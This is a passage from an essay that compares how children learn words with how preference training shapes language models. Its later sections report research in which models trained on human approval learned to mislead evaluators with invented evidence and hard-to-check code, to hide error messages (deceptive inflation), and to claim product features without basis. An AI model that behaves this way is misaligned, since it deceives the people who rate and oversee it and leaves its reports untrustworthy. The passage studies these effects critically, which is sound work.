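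Evidence about feedback and names is harder to find. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* describes an experiment in which 24-month-old children saw two familiar objects and an unfamiliar one and heard a name. They picked the right object more than 70 percent of the time, even when the name was new to them. Five minutes later, only the children who had received feedback on their choices did better than chance when choosing among the newly named objects. Adults giving this kind of feedback usually repeat the name with the object in view, so the children may have benefited from hearing the name again rather than from learning that they had chosen correctly.

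### Giving models more than a vote

Developers can collect more than a single vote. For HelpSteer2, a dataset Nvidia released in 2024, raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Five such scores can combine in 3,125 ways, so together they could carry up to 11.6 bits, almost twice as many as "No, that's a cow". The real figure must be much lower because helpful answers are usually correct and coherent.

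A rubric breaks quality into a written list of criteria, such as whether an answer gives the right date and whether it explains the longbow. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early use of rubrics in training, and the practice has spread quickly among developers who want to train models on open-ended tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) traces the practice to methods for evaluating finished models, and mentions programs that infer criteria from people's pairwise choices. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a language model usually judges the answer on each criterion, and the developers combine the verdicts into a single reward.

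Adding up the points can undo some of the benefit. Suppose a rubric awards one point each for the right date, an explanation of the longbow and clear prose. A clear answer that explains the longbow but wrongly dates the battle to 1356 scores two points, and so does a muddled answer that explains the longbow and gives the right date. The rubric scored accuracy and style separately, but the total doesn't show which one an answer lacked. Developers can avoid this by giving the date more weight, or by awarding nothing to an answer that gets it wrong.

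Some reward models write a criticism of an answer before they score it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) credits this with making the scores more accurate and easier to interpret, but the model in training may still receive only the score. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses comments instead of scores. The model learns which answers go with which comments, much as an image generator learns which pictures go with which captions, and can then produce the kind of answer that would go with a favourable comment. A remark such as "clear, but the date is ten years late" is used in full, so the praise and the criticism aren't reduced to a single mediocre score.

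*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much the extra words help. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to write short stories, with the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Claude wrote a detailed assessment of each story, then scored it out of 100. Training the small model directly on these scores, with about 100,000 assessments, raised its stories' scores by 39 points, which Ye and Benton treated as the most that training could achieve.

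They then tried to get the same improvement with fewer assessments. A second copy of the small model learned to imitate the expert's written assessments, and its scores replaced the expert's as the reward. The expert periodically assessed new stories, and the imitator learned from those too. This method achieved about 80 percent of the improvement with as little as a twentieth of the assessments, and all of it with a third. Imitators that learned only from the expert's scores were much less robust, and the story-writing model soon learned to get higher scores from them without writing better stories. In a separate task, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI safety experiments, a tenth as many written assessments were enough for the full improvement.

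Condensing the expert's views into a rubric worked less well. For the stories, the rubric achieved about 35 percent of the improvement with a fiftieth of the assessments, and revising it later added little. For the experiment plans, rubrics did no better than an ordinary grading instruction. A general list of criteria evidently leaves out much of what the expert would say about a particular story.

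Ye and Benton used a language model as their expert, and people may write less consistent comments. They measured success against the full improvement from training on the expert's scores alone, and adding written comments achieved that improvement with fewer scores. Rich feedback thus replaced a larger amount of poor feedback, but the amount of feedback has little to do with what a learner's words are about.

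### Whether richer feedback would satisfy the objector

If the richness of feedback were what grounds a child's words, developers could ground a model's words by asking raters for paragraphs instead of votes. The objector probably wouldn't accept this, since the imaginary talkative rater replied at length and her replies still didn't depend on the date of the Battle of Crécy. Cojocariu wouldn't be persuaded either, because the model would still be borrowing its connection to the world, even through longer messages.

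Coyne's remedy would provide separate scores for correctness, which look more promising. But a rater who doesn't check the facts only scores how correct the answer seems, and if a rater does check them, a plain vote would also depend on the truth.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory gives no special role to rich feedback either. Natural selection gave the frog's detector its function through feedback even cruder than a vote. Frogs that caught more food tended to leave more offspring, but nothing indicated which part of an unsuccessful frog's eye or brain was at fault. If that process could produce a state about flies, one bit per comparison can be enough to produce a state about dates.

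Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's detector is for flies, food or small dark moving things, so a critic might reply that the frog is a bad model to follow. Richer feedback might settle such questions. A rater who writes "it was 1346, I checked" is fairly clearly correcting the date, not the style. But a single vote can already separate truth from style when the more accurate answer is the clumsier one. Even long praise for an answer that is both polished and true may not show which quality the rater is rewarding.

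A written comment can't easily copy the "that" in the father's reply, "That's a cow." The reply tells his daughter which of 64 names is right, but it helps her only if she knows which thing he means by "that", and she knows because they are both looking at it. When a rater writes "that date is wrong", she is referring to four digits on a screen.

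## Whether learner and evaluator share a scene

The father's "That's a cow" helps his daughter learn the word partly because they are both looking at the same animal. A rater and a text-only model share only a prompt and some answers. A shared scene helps a child work out what a word refers to, and some philosophers hold that without one, her first words would not be about anything.

### Davidson's triangle

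The American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *Externalisms*, gives the best-known argument for this view. He starts with a creature on its own and adds one thing at a time. Applied to the girl at the fence, the steps are:

1. A girl on her own reacts in the same way whenever a cow is near. The cow causes her reaction, but so do the light coming from it, the image in her eye and, much further back, whatever led to there being cows at all. Nothing in her behaviour singles out one of these causes.
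2. Her father reacts to cows too. Different light reaches his eyes and different nerves fire in his brain, so these can't be what they are both reacting to. The two chains of causes meet at the cow.
3. Each of them notices the other's reactions and comes to associate them with cows.
4. Occasionally their reactions differ. Someone has put a wooden cow in the field, and she says "cow" but he doesn't. They can both notice this difference, which makes room for the idea that one of them is wrong.

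Davidson calls this triangulation, after the surveying method of locating something by sighting it from two places. He thinks it is necessary for having thoughts about the world, but not sufficient. Lionesses hunting a gazelle watch each other as well as the gazelle. An African bird leads people to wild hives and corrects their course when they stray, yet Davidson sees no reason to credit it with beliefs or intentions. He says language is also needed, but admits that this answer is unhelpful because it assumes what he wanted to explain.

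Davidson writes that fear of punishment can't by itself teach a learner that anything is wrong with what she did except that other people don't like it. A child has mastered "cow" only when she grasps that "That's a cow" can be false whatever anyone says. One sign that she has grasped this is that she will change her mind because a different answer fits what she sees, and not just because her father disagrees. Correction alone would therefore leave a child roughly where the objector thinks preference training leaves a model. Davidson thinks the shared cow makes it possible for her to get further, though he doubts that anyone can explain how she does.

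The teacher doesn't even have to be right at first. Suppose a father teaches "cow" by pointing at wooden cows that he has mistaken for real ones. Davidson holds that the wooden cows belong to what the daughter means by the word, because they are all she has to learn from so far. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes Davidson's description of such teaching as a performance that "bestows a content on language", rather than as one person grasping a meaning that was already there. Mandelkern and Linzen would disagree, since they think a word usually keeps the reference it already has among other speakers.

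### Too many common causes

Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out Davidson's argument premise by premise and finds that a second person does little to narrow down the causes. Two people watching the news on television exclaim at the same moment. The screen caused both reactions, but so did the signal, the studio and the distant events in the report. Likewise, the girl and her father are both reacting to the cow, but the cow's mother and the farmer who put it in the field also helped cause both reactions.

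A natural fix is to pick the last cause that the two reactions share. In the fence example, the last shared cause is the cow, which is the right answer. In the television example, it is the screen, even though the viewers may be talking about a flood on another continent.

Ludwig also denies that the idea of error requires another speaker. For example, a woman who sees what she takes for a man on a hillside can walk closer, find a small withered tree, and discover her own mistake by comparing the two views. Another objection to Davidson's position is that it implies that animals without language have no beliefs. People ordinarily explain why a dog is barking up the wrong tree by saying it thinks the squirrel is there, and Ludwig sees no better explanation.

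In Ludwig's example, the woman on the hillside managed without an evaluator, but she could walk closer to what she saw. A text-only model can compare two passages that disagree about the date of the Battle of Crécy and check them against a third, but it can't move closer to an object for a better look. The example therefore counts against the need for a *shared* scene and leaves open whether a learner needs a scene of her own.

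He also argues that whether someone has a concept depends on what she can do with it now, not on how she acquired it. This would help defenders of models, because a model that learned "cow" from text might then show that it had the concept by using the word correctly once it had a camera. Coelho Mollo and Millière can't use this defence, because on their theory the history of a state determines what it is about.

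### Teaching someone to say "red"

Quine's argument concerns the teacher more than the learner. In *Word and Object*, he imagines people using "Red" as a complete remark about whatever is in front of them. To teach it, a critic looks at the learner and at what the learner is looking at, and approves if it is red. Red light has to reach the critic's eyes as well as the learner's. "Ouch" is different, because the critic doesn't feel the learner's pain and must go by a wince or a visible blow.

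A square tile casts a different lopsided shape on the eye of everyone in the room, yet they all call it square. Quine concludes that the things a child learns to name from examples must look similar enough to her from one occasion to the next, and similar enough to her and her teacher at the same moment for them to share the occasion. Ordinary physical objects meet both conditions, which is why he thinks they come first in language.

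This argument works only if the critic's approval depends on whether the thing is red. The critic usually finds out by looking, but Quine allows that a critic may approve "Red" on indirect evidence without seeing the object. A father on the telephone who knows that every fire engine in town is red can properly approve when his daughter says that a red one is going past. Even "Ouch" can be taught, although only the learner feels the pain, because pain has outward signs. The argument therefore supports requiring evaluators to have some way of learning the facts, and sharing the learner's view is only the most convenient way.

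The learner also doesn't need to see what the critic sees. Quine describes a man who can't tell red from green in the normal way but has learned from the same approval to call the right things red, using brightness, shape and setting. He knows that fires are red and grass isn't, and that lobsters are red only after boiling. Kemp's *'Let the ideas fall where they may'* quotes a later passage in which Quine wonders how we could know that two people have the same idea of red, and adds "who cares?" so far as communication is concerned.

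### Looking where the speaker looks

Toddlers use a speaker's attention to work out what a new word names, even when they are looking at something else. In experiments in the early 1990s, the psychologist Dare Baldwin waited until a child was busy with one unfamiliar toy, then looked into a bucket at another, which the child couldn't see, and named it. By about 18 months, children took the word to be the name of the toy in the bucket, not the one in their hands.

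Children learn words more easily when the adult follows the child's attention. Michael Tomasello and Jeffrey Farrar (1986) filmed 24 children playing with their mothers at 15 and 21 months. They looked at moments when mother and child were attending to the same thing. Children whose mothers talked about what already interested them tended to have larger vocabularies at 21 months, and those whose mothers tried to redirect them tended to have smaller ones. Tomasello and Farrar then taught new words to ten 17-month-olds, who learned better when the adult named something they were already attending to.

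Timing seems to matter for verbs as well. *Verbs in Mothers' Input to Six-Month-Olds* reports that mothers mostly matched their verbs closely to something they or the baby was doing, and that this predicted how many verbs the child could say at 24 months. Children who heard more verbs spoken over two seconds away from the action could say fewer verbs at that age.

### Live, recorded and on a video call

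A recording can give a child the same words and pictures as a live speaker, but a recorded speaker can't respond to her. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003), which reports the Mandarin experiment that Bender and Koller mention, compared live speakers with recordings. At nine months, infants are losing the ability to hear some differences between foreign speech sounds. In American infants of this age, 12 in-person sessions with Mandarin speakers reversed this loss for Mandarin, while 12 sessions in English did not. Infants who got recordings of the same Mandarin speakers and materials, either with pictures or as sound alone, did no better than those who had heard only English.

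The infants who were given recordings also paid significantly less attention, according to the University of Washington's *Researchers learning about language learning* (2003), so they may have learned less because they were watching less. The experiment tested only whether the infants could tell sounds apart. It also changed two things at once, because the live speakers were both responsive and in the room.

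Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff (2014) used video calls to separate physical presence from timely response. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how they taught four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a way of turning a toy, to children between 24 and 30 months old. Some children met the experimenter in person and others talked to her on a video call. The rest watched a recording of her call with another child, so her questions and pauses were not timed to their responses. In the test, two film clips played side by side while a voice asked the child to find "meeping". Children learned the verbs in person and on the call, but not from the recording. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* concludes that learning depends on a timely and meaningful response, even through a screen.

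Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, ran a harder test with 176 toddlers. As in Baldwin's experiments, an adult looked into a container that hid one of two new objects and named what was inside, calling it a "modi". She was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or kept to a script. The child then had to pick out the real object four times, so guessing would give an average score of 2:

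| How the adult taught the word | 24 months | 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responding to the child | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, keeping to a script | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On live video, responding to the child | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On recorded video | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The younger children did reliably better than chance only with a responsive adult in the room. The older ones also learned from an adult in the room who ignored what they did. Neither age group reliably learned from an adult on video, responsive or not. The result for the younger children is weaker than it looks because the differences between their four conditions were not reliable.

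Troseth and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from Roseberry's. The children in Roseberry's study heard each verb 12 times and played games with the experimenter first, while those in Troseth's heard "modi" four times. Roseberry's group also learned the verbs and took the test on a screen, whereas Troseth's had to apply a word from the screen to an object in their hands. Nearly all the children in Troseth's study watched television regularly, and none had used video calls, so they may have assumed that people on screens don't talk about things in the room. In a similar study, more children learned the word when a parent pointed out that the toys on the screen were the same as the ones beside them.

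A shared place therefore seems to help toddlers see that a word applies to their own surroundings, but they rely on it less as they grow. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* found no advantage for a reader in the room over one on a video call, or even over a video that only appeared to respond. A word that a four-year-old learns on a video call seems to be as much about its object as one learned in person.

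### Words without a shared sight

Blind children are a harder case for the view that a word gets its meaning from things that learner and teacher both see. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl, Kelli, who used "look" competently at about three. When told to look up, she raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. When allowed to touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it lightly, but when allowed to look, she explored it all over with her hands.

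For Kelli, looking meant finding out about things in the best way she had. She and her mother shared the same toy, though only her mother could see it. Colour words are harder because she couldn't tell by touch or sound that a tomato was red. She still learned that objects have colours and ideas don't, but she had to ask other people which object was which colour. Quine's colour-blind man can use brightness and shape, whereas Kelli depended entirely on what sighted people told her for colours. That is close to a text-only model's position, yet few people would say that her word "red" was about what sighted people approve of.

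This is good evidence that a word can be about a property the learner has never perceived. It doesn't show that a child could learn words without any shared scenes, because Kelli spent her days handling things other people were talking about.

Many other words have nothing that anyone could point to. Quine says that people learn "sake" only from sentences that contain it. They can begin to understand "molecule" by comparing sizes, with a molecule smaller than a speck of dust as the speck is smaller than a gnat, but he thinks they get a proper notion only by learning how physicists use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière add "university", which people learn from social practices and not from contact with particular buildings. Davidson recognised the difficulty in arithmetic, where teacher and pupil have no object they can both observe. His triangle is an account of the earliest words, and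 he doesn't claim that every later word needs a triangle of its own.

People also learn the date of the Battle of Crécy from words. A history teacher who corrects 1356 to 1346 in a pupil's essay shares the essay with her, but neither of them saw the battle. A rater who marks down the same error in a model's answer likewise shares a text with the model. The pupil has an advantage over the model, though, because she has seen fields, held sticks and perhaps fired a toy bow.

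### What raters and models share

A rater and a text-only model do share one kind of object, text. Suppose a user asks for a poem of 14 lines and one answer has only 13. The rater reads the same text that the model produced, and the line is missing from it. The model processes pieces of words as lists of numbers while the rater sees letters, but Quine's observers also see different shapes when they look at the same tile. Words such as "line" and "paragraph" may therefore have much of the connection to a shared object that "cow" has in the example of the cow at the fence.

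Even here, one side of Davidson's triangle is missing. The girl sees her father react to the cow and can compare his reaction with hers. A model usually doesn't encounter the rater's vote as a reaction to anything, because developers use the vote to adjust the model later. A user who replies "that's only 13 lines" comes closer, since the model can take that into account in the same conversation.

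Many current models also accept images, and preference training on images can look a lot like Quine's lesson. A rater sees a cow in a photograph, compares two descriptions of the photograph, and marks down the description that mentions a horse. Both the rater and the model have the photograph, and the rating depends on what it shows. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, such ratings could give the model's internal states the function of tracking cows in pictures.

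Image input alone would not do this. In Flamingo, for example, developers connected an image-processing program to a language model without changing that model's parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the language model keeps whatever grounding it got from its earlier training, and that the connection adds none.

They take the same view of robots. SayCan (2022) used a language model to break a spoken request into simple actions for a robot to carry out. Nobody trained the language model further on whether the robot succeeded, so having a body made no difference to what the model's words were about. RT-2 and OpenVLA are vision-language-action models, which learn to turn camera images and instructions into movements. If an internal state of such a model helps the robot grasp a cup because it carries information about where the cup is, training can keep that state for that reason.

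In their 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that the most interesting cases are now models of this type, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train them on images, language, data about the robot's own posture and movements, and descriptions of its tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training keeps some of the resulting states because they help the robot bring about a particular outcome in its surroundings.

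The strength of this argument depends on what the training rewards. A robot that learns to copy recorded movements is rewarded for matching the recording, much as CLIP is rewarded for matching pictures with captions. The people in the recordings presumably did pick up the cup, so the cup still influences what the robot learns, but only through them. The argument is stronger for a robot that practises and keeps whatever movements get the cup onto the shelf.

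Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, asks how such a model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, which people also tune until it guides successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the controller may have very simple content, since they already allow this for very simple organisms. Davidson could not accept that answer, because he thinks a machine can sort cows from other things, and react to them just as we do, without judging that anything is a cow.

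Models that operate a computer fall between text-only models and robots. If a user asks for a folder called "Holiday", the user and the model can both check whether it is there, and training can reward the model for creating it. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such a system may combine a language model with memory, search and other tools, so it is unclear which part has meaningful content. The word "folder" might be about folders because of what the whole system does, even if the language model on its own had no connection to folders.

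### A verdict for each type of word

Whether the lack of a shared scene sets a text-only model apart from a child depends on the word:

| Type of word | How children learn it | Is the missing scene decisive? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of visible things, such as "cow" | Usually with the thing nearby | Possibly, if a learner's first words need a scene |
| "Red" and "look" | Usually by sight, but blind children learn them too | Not if it means a shared sight |
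| "Molecule", "university", "Crécy" | Mostly from talk and text | Not for the word taken singly |
| "Line", "paragraph" | With a text in view | No, since rater and model share the text |

The difference in the first row is the only one that might be decisive, and it matters for vocabulary as a whole rather than for any single word. A child could learn "cow" from a description, but only with the help of other words, and every real child has learned some of those in the presence of the things they name. The only exception is Izzy, a boy Mandelkern and Linzen imagine in a sensory deprivation chamber, so no real child can refute the claim that a first vocabulary needs a scene.

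The claim also depends on a theory in which the scene matters, such as Davidson's or Harnad's. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a second-hand connection to the world is enough if training selected for it. And if a word refers because of its history, all later speakers can rely on the scenes in which the first speakers used it.

Even if a scene is necessary, the evaluator may not have to be in it. The girl whose father wore a blindfold learned "cow" by looking where other people looked. The Tseltal infants apparently learned greeting titles from people who were greeting someone else. In both cases the learner shared a scene with speakers, but not with anyone who was judging what she said. The important difference might therefore be between learning among things and learning from text alone. Preference ratings didn't create that difference, and not every model learns from text alone.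 A robot that reaches for the wrong cup, hears "no, the blue one" and learns from the remark shares a scene with both the cup and the person correcting it.

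## What the evaluator can check

The girl's father can look at the animal in the field and see that it is a cow, but a rater with a few minutes to judge a paragraph about a drug's side effects may have only the paragraph to go by. In the imaginary cases of the Sunday father and the talkative rater, the evaluator's access to the thing described seemed to matter more than how fast or rich the feedback was.

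### The checking threshold

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many archers the English had at the Battle of Crécy. One answer gives a range and adds that historians disagree, which is true. The other says there were exactly 6,214, a figure the model has made up. A rater who can check the claim picks the true answer. A rater who can't check it goes by how the answers sound, and because raters tend to favour confidence, the true answer then wins only 30 percent of the time. If raters can check a share c of such claims, the true answer wins this share of all comparisons:

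c × 1 + (1 − c) × 0.3 = 0.3 + 0.7c

If raters can check 30 percent of the claims, they prefer the true claim in 51 percent of comparisons. If they can check only 20 percent, they prefer it in 44 percent. Below the break-even point of 2/7, or about 29 percent, training favours the false claim. These figures are illustrative, not measurements.

The break-even point depends on how often raters choose the true answer without checking. If they chose it in 40 percent of unchecked comparisons, they would need to check only a sixth of the claims to break even. If they chose it in 10 percent, they would need to check four-ninths. If checking led them to the true answer only nine times out of ten, the break-even point in the original example would rise from 29 to 33 percent.

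Training then exaggerates the lead of whichever answer gets more votes. With enough votes, DPO multiplies the model's odds between two answers by the odds in the votes raised to the power 1/β. Developers often set β to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose a model at first gives each of two answers half the time. After training, it will give the true answer about 60 percent of the time if that answer wins 51 percent of the votes, but only about 8 percent of the time if it wins 44 percent.

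The calculation assumes that the model can't tell which claims raters can check. If it can, there is no single break-even point. True answers win every comparison on claims raters can check and lose 70 percent of the other comparisons, so the same training could reward accuracy about famous dates and bluffing about obscure ones.

### Evaluators against the clock

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of effect with real evaluators. They used two small models that are now very old.

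In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators from the freelancing site Upwork had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues scored the reading judgments against verdicts from people who had no time limit, and the programming judgments against an average of 34 ready-made tests per program.

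Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest of the ready-made tests. They chose two easy tests because evaluators in a pilot study had written only two or three simple ones for each program.

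Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely improved:

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
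| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss after the model was trained. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators don't seem to have become careless. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27 percent of the ready-made ones.

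In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, using the answer key for reading and all the tests for programming. The models became more accurate, but approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators accepted wrong answers far less often than after the original training. On the reading task, the reward depended only on which answer the model chose, so its arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. The control run suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading answers. It also suggests that training on these evaluators' votes would have been a poor way to produce the more accurate models, because their approval hardly reflected the improvement.

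Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and found serious problems with the reading task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The model being trained received only the beginning of the passage, which was not enough to determine the answer in an estimated 86 to 88 percent of cases. When they reran the training, the model learned to pick the same letter about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

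Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with general preferences, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the gain must have come from the full passages. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. Wen's team replied that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often can't read everything.

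Even if the limits were intentional, the reading experiment tests training in which the reward model can check almost nothing against the passage, so it is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where raters can check at least some claims. Chandna and colleagues' result fits the idea that access to the facts makes training favour accuracy. However, they gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, so we can't tell whether the result came from what the evaluator could check, what the learner could read, or both.

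### Judging from a log file

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models evaluators who see only part of what happened. After an AI system carries out a task, the evaluator sees some trace of it, such as a log file. She forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value according to that belief. Standard preference training treats her votes as judgments of what the system did, though they depend on what she thinks it did. With enough votes, training therefore favours the system whose work looks best to her.

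Suppose the system that looks best isn't the best one, and the best one doesn't look best. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always leave the same trace, the best-looking system must then have at least one of two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The evaluator overestimates its work by more, on average, than she would overestimate the best system's, and this makes it look better to her.
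- **Overjustification.** She underestimates its work by less than she would underestimate the best system's, but the work is worse, because the system has paid too high a price for making a good impression.

Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points to the evaluator, a failure with an error message −5, and a failure with the message hidden −6. If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors averages 2.5 points, and one that hides them averages 2.

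When the log has no record of the installation, the evaluator thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the assistant hid a failure and a nine-in-ten chance that it never tried, which is worth 0. She therefore values the missing record at −0.6, and the assistant that hides its errors seems to average 4.7 points. She would prefer the open assistant only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

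Making evaluators more suspicious does not always help, because it can lead to overjustification. In Lang and colleagues' second example, the software prints nothing when an installation succeeds. An evaluator who suspects that no output means the assistant skipped the installation will prefer an assistant that produces pages of detail, even though she would rather not read them. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he has worked and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

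Both faults can also arise with DPO. Lang and colleagues suggest taking the evaluator's beliefs into account when interpreting the votes, and this produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so it was impossible to infer from the votes how much the evaluator minded the hiding.

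Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, the study that linked RLHF to indifference to truth, found something close to deceptive inflation in a simulated shop. Customers could see only the price of each product and had to ask an AI assistant about everything else. Training for immediate customer satisfaction had these effects on how often the assistant said that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted:

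| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The customers couldn't check the assistant's claims when they rated its help, so an unfounded "yes" could please them as much as a true one. In its work on hindsight, the same team found that showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the help largely corrects this kind of problem.

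Lang and colleagues' argument applies to people as well as computers. A father who asks whether his son has brushed his teeth may have only a wet toothbrush as evidence. If the boy wets the brush without using it, he is inflating his performance. If he makes his father inspect every tooth, he is overjustifying it. In both cases, the boy's answer is about his teeth, regardless of what his father can see.

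Evaluators can also misjudge something they can see in full. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish a lack of information from a lack of competence. Their example of missing information is evaluators who watched a video of a simulated robot hand and believed it was grasping a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. A second camera might have helped them. Someone who lacks competence may be unable to tell whether a mathematical proof is correct even with every line in front of her, and showing her more won't help. The father at the fence has both information and competence, since he can see the animal and can tell a cow from a bison.

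### Toothache, germs and Santa Claus

Caregivers can't check everything either. When a child says her tooth hurts, nobody else can feel the pain. This was a problem for Skinner, because his account of how approval teaches a word like "red" assumes a stimulus that reaches both the speaker and the people who approve. Skinner (1945), in *The operational analysis of psychological terms*, proposed four ways in which a community could still teach words for private sensations:

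1. **Visible circumstances.** Something that other people can see, such as a decayed tooth or a grazed knee, usually accompanies the pain. In a similar way, a blind man can learn the names of objects by touch from a teacher who identifies them by sight.
2. **Visible reactions.** The child holds her jaw, groans or cries. Skinner thought that people usually teach "toothache" like this, and he admitted that they sometimes guess wrong.
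3. **The child's own behaviour.** She learns "talking" while others can hear her, but she also feels herself doing it. Later she can use the word for talking silently to herself.
4. **Resemblance.** She learns "sharp" from pins and knives, then uses it for a pain that feels similar.

Skinner thought there were no other ways, and that this explained why people have never developed a stable and uniform vocabulary for private events. Still, the word "toothache" works well enough. It refers to the pain and not to holding one's jaw, since people can hide a toothache to avoid the dentist. A child can also win sympathy by faking a stomach ache on a school morning, but "stomach ache" doesn't come to mean whatever wins sympathy.

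A word can therefore be about something the evaluator has never observed and can judge only by signs. But the comparison with models is limited, because the child feels the toothache and so has better access to it than her mother does. A text-only model has nothing comparable to make up for what a rater can't check.

Germs are a closer comparison because neither mother nor child can see them. When the daughter says that germs make people ill, the mother approves because doctors and teachers have told her the same. Her approval depends, through a chain of other people, on someone who looked through a microscope. A rater who looks up the date of the Battle of Crécy is in much the same position, relying on historians who relied on chronicles.

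People disagree about whether anyone can check claims about God. A religious parent may correct a child who says that God lives on the moon, relying on scripture or tradition. A believer and an atheist can still understand each other when they argue about whether God exists. If the word "God" were about whatever a child's parents approved of, children from religious and atheist families would have nothing to disagree about.

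Santa Claus is different again, because the parents know the truth. They praise a child for leaving out a carrot for the reindeer, then eat half of it themselves. Every adult she meets may approve of what she says about Santa, even though it is false. When she recognises her mother's handwriting on a present, she concludes that Santa didn't bring it. If "Santa brought it" had meant only that adults would smile, the handwriting would have given her no reason to think she was wrong. She learned the story through approval, but approval didn't determine what would make it true. This supports the weak reading of the tu quoque reply, although she could discover her mistake only because she had evidence that didn't come from approval.

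### The same divide on both sides

Raters, for their part, can check a good deal. They can add up a column of figures, count the lines of a poem or run a short program. Sorting examples by evaluator and by kind of claim puts both caregivers and raters in both columns:

| Evaluator | Can usually check | Usually can't check in the time available |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver | Whether the animal is a cow; whether the shoes are in the garden | Whether a tooth hurts; whether germs caused a cold; what happened at nursery |
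| Rater | Whether a sum is right; whether a poem has 14 lines; the date of Crécy, with a reference book | Whether a long program works for every input; what a long passage implies; whether a treatment for a rare disease is safe |

What an evaluator can check depends on time and tools. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could run the programs, but the handful of simple tests they used missed many faults. Parents seldom ring the teacher to find out what happened at nursery, though they could.

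Caregivers may still be able to check a larger share of what they judge than raters can. Toddlers talk mostly about things nearby, so parents can check much of what they say by looking. People ask chatbots about almost anything, often because they don't know the answer themselves. The gap narrows as a child grows up. The parents of a sixteen-year-old may be unable to check her calculus homework or her account of where she was last night, but few people would say that her words are losing their connection to the world.

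### Experts, search engines and AI assistants

Developers can make more claims checkable by choosing better evaluators or giving them better tools. Coyne mentions first-hand knowledge, testimony and expertise as credentials for raters whose judgments are meant as evidence about facts. Caregivers rely on the same three. A father knows the cow first-hand, knows about germs from what others have told him, and may have expertise as a vet.

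Asking several raters and taking the majority verdict is a cheaper option, but it can make the verdict less accurate. Coyne suggests that reasoning like Condorcet's may justify using the majority verdict for factual questions. Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If each is more likely to be wrong, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter.

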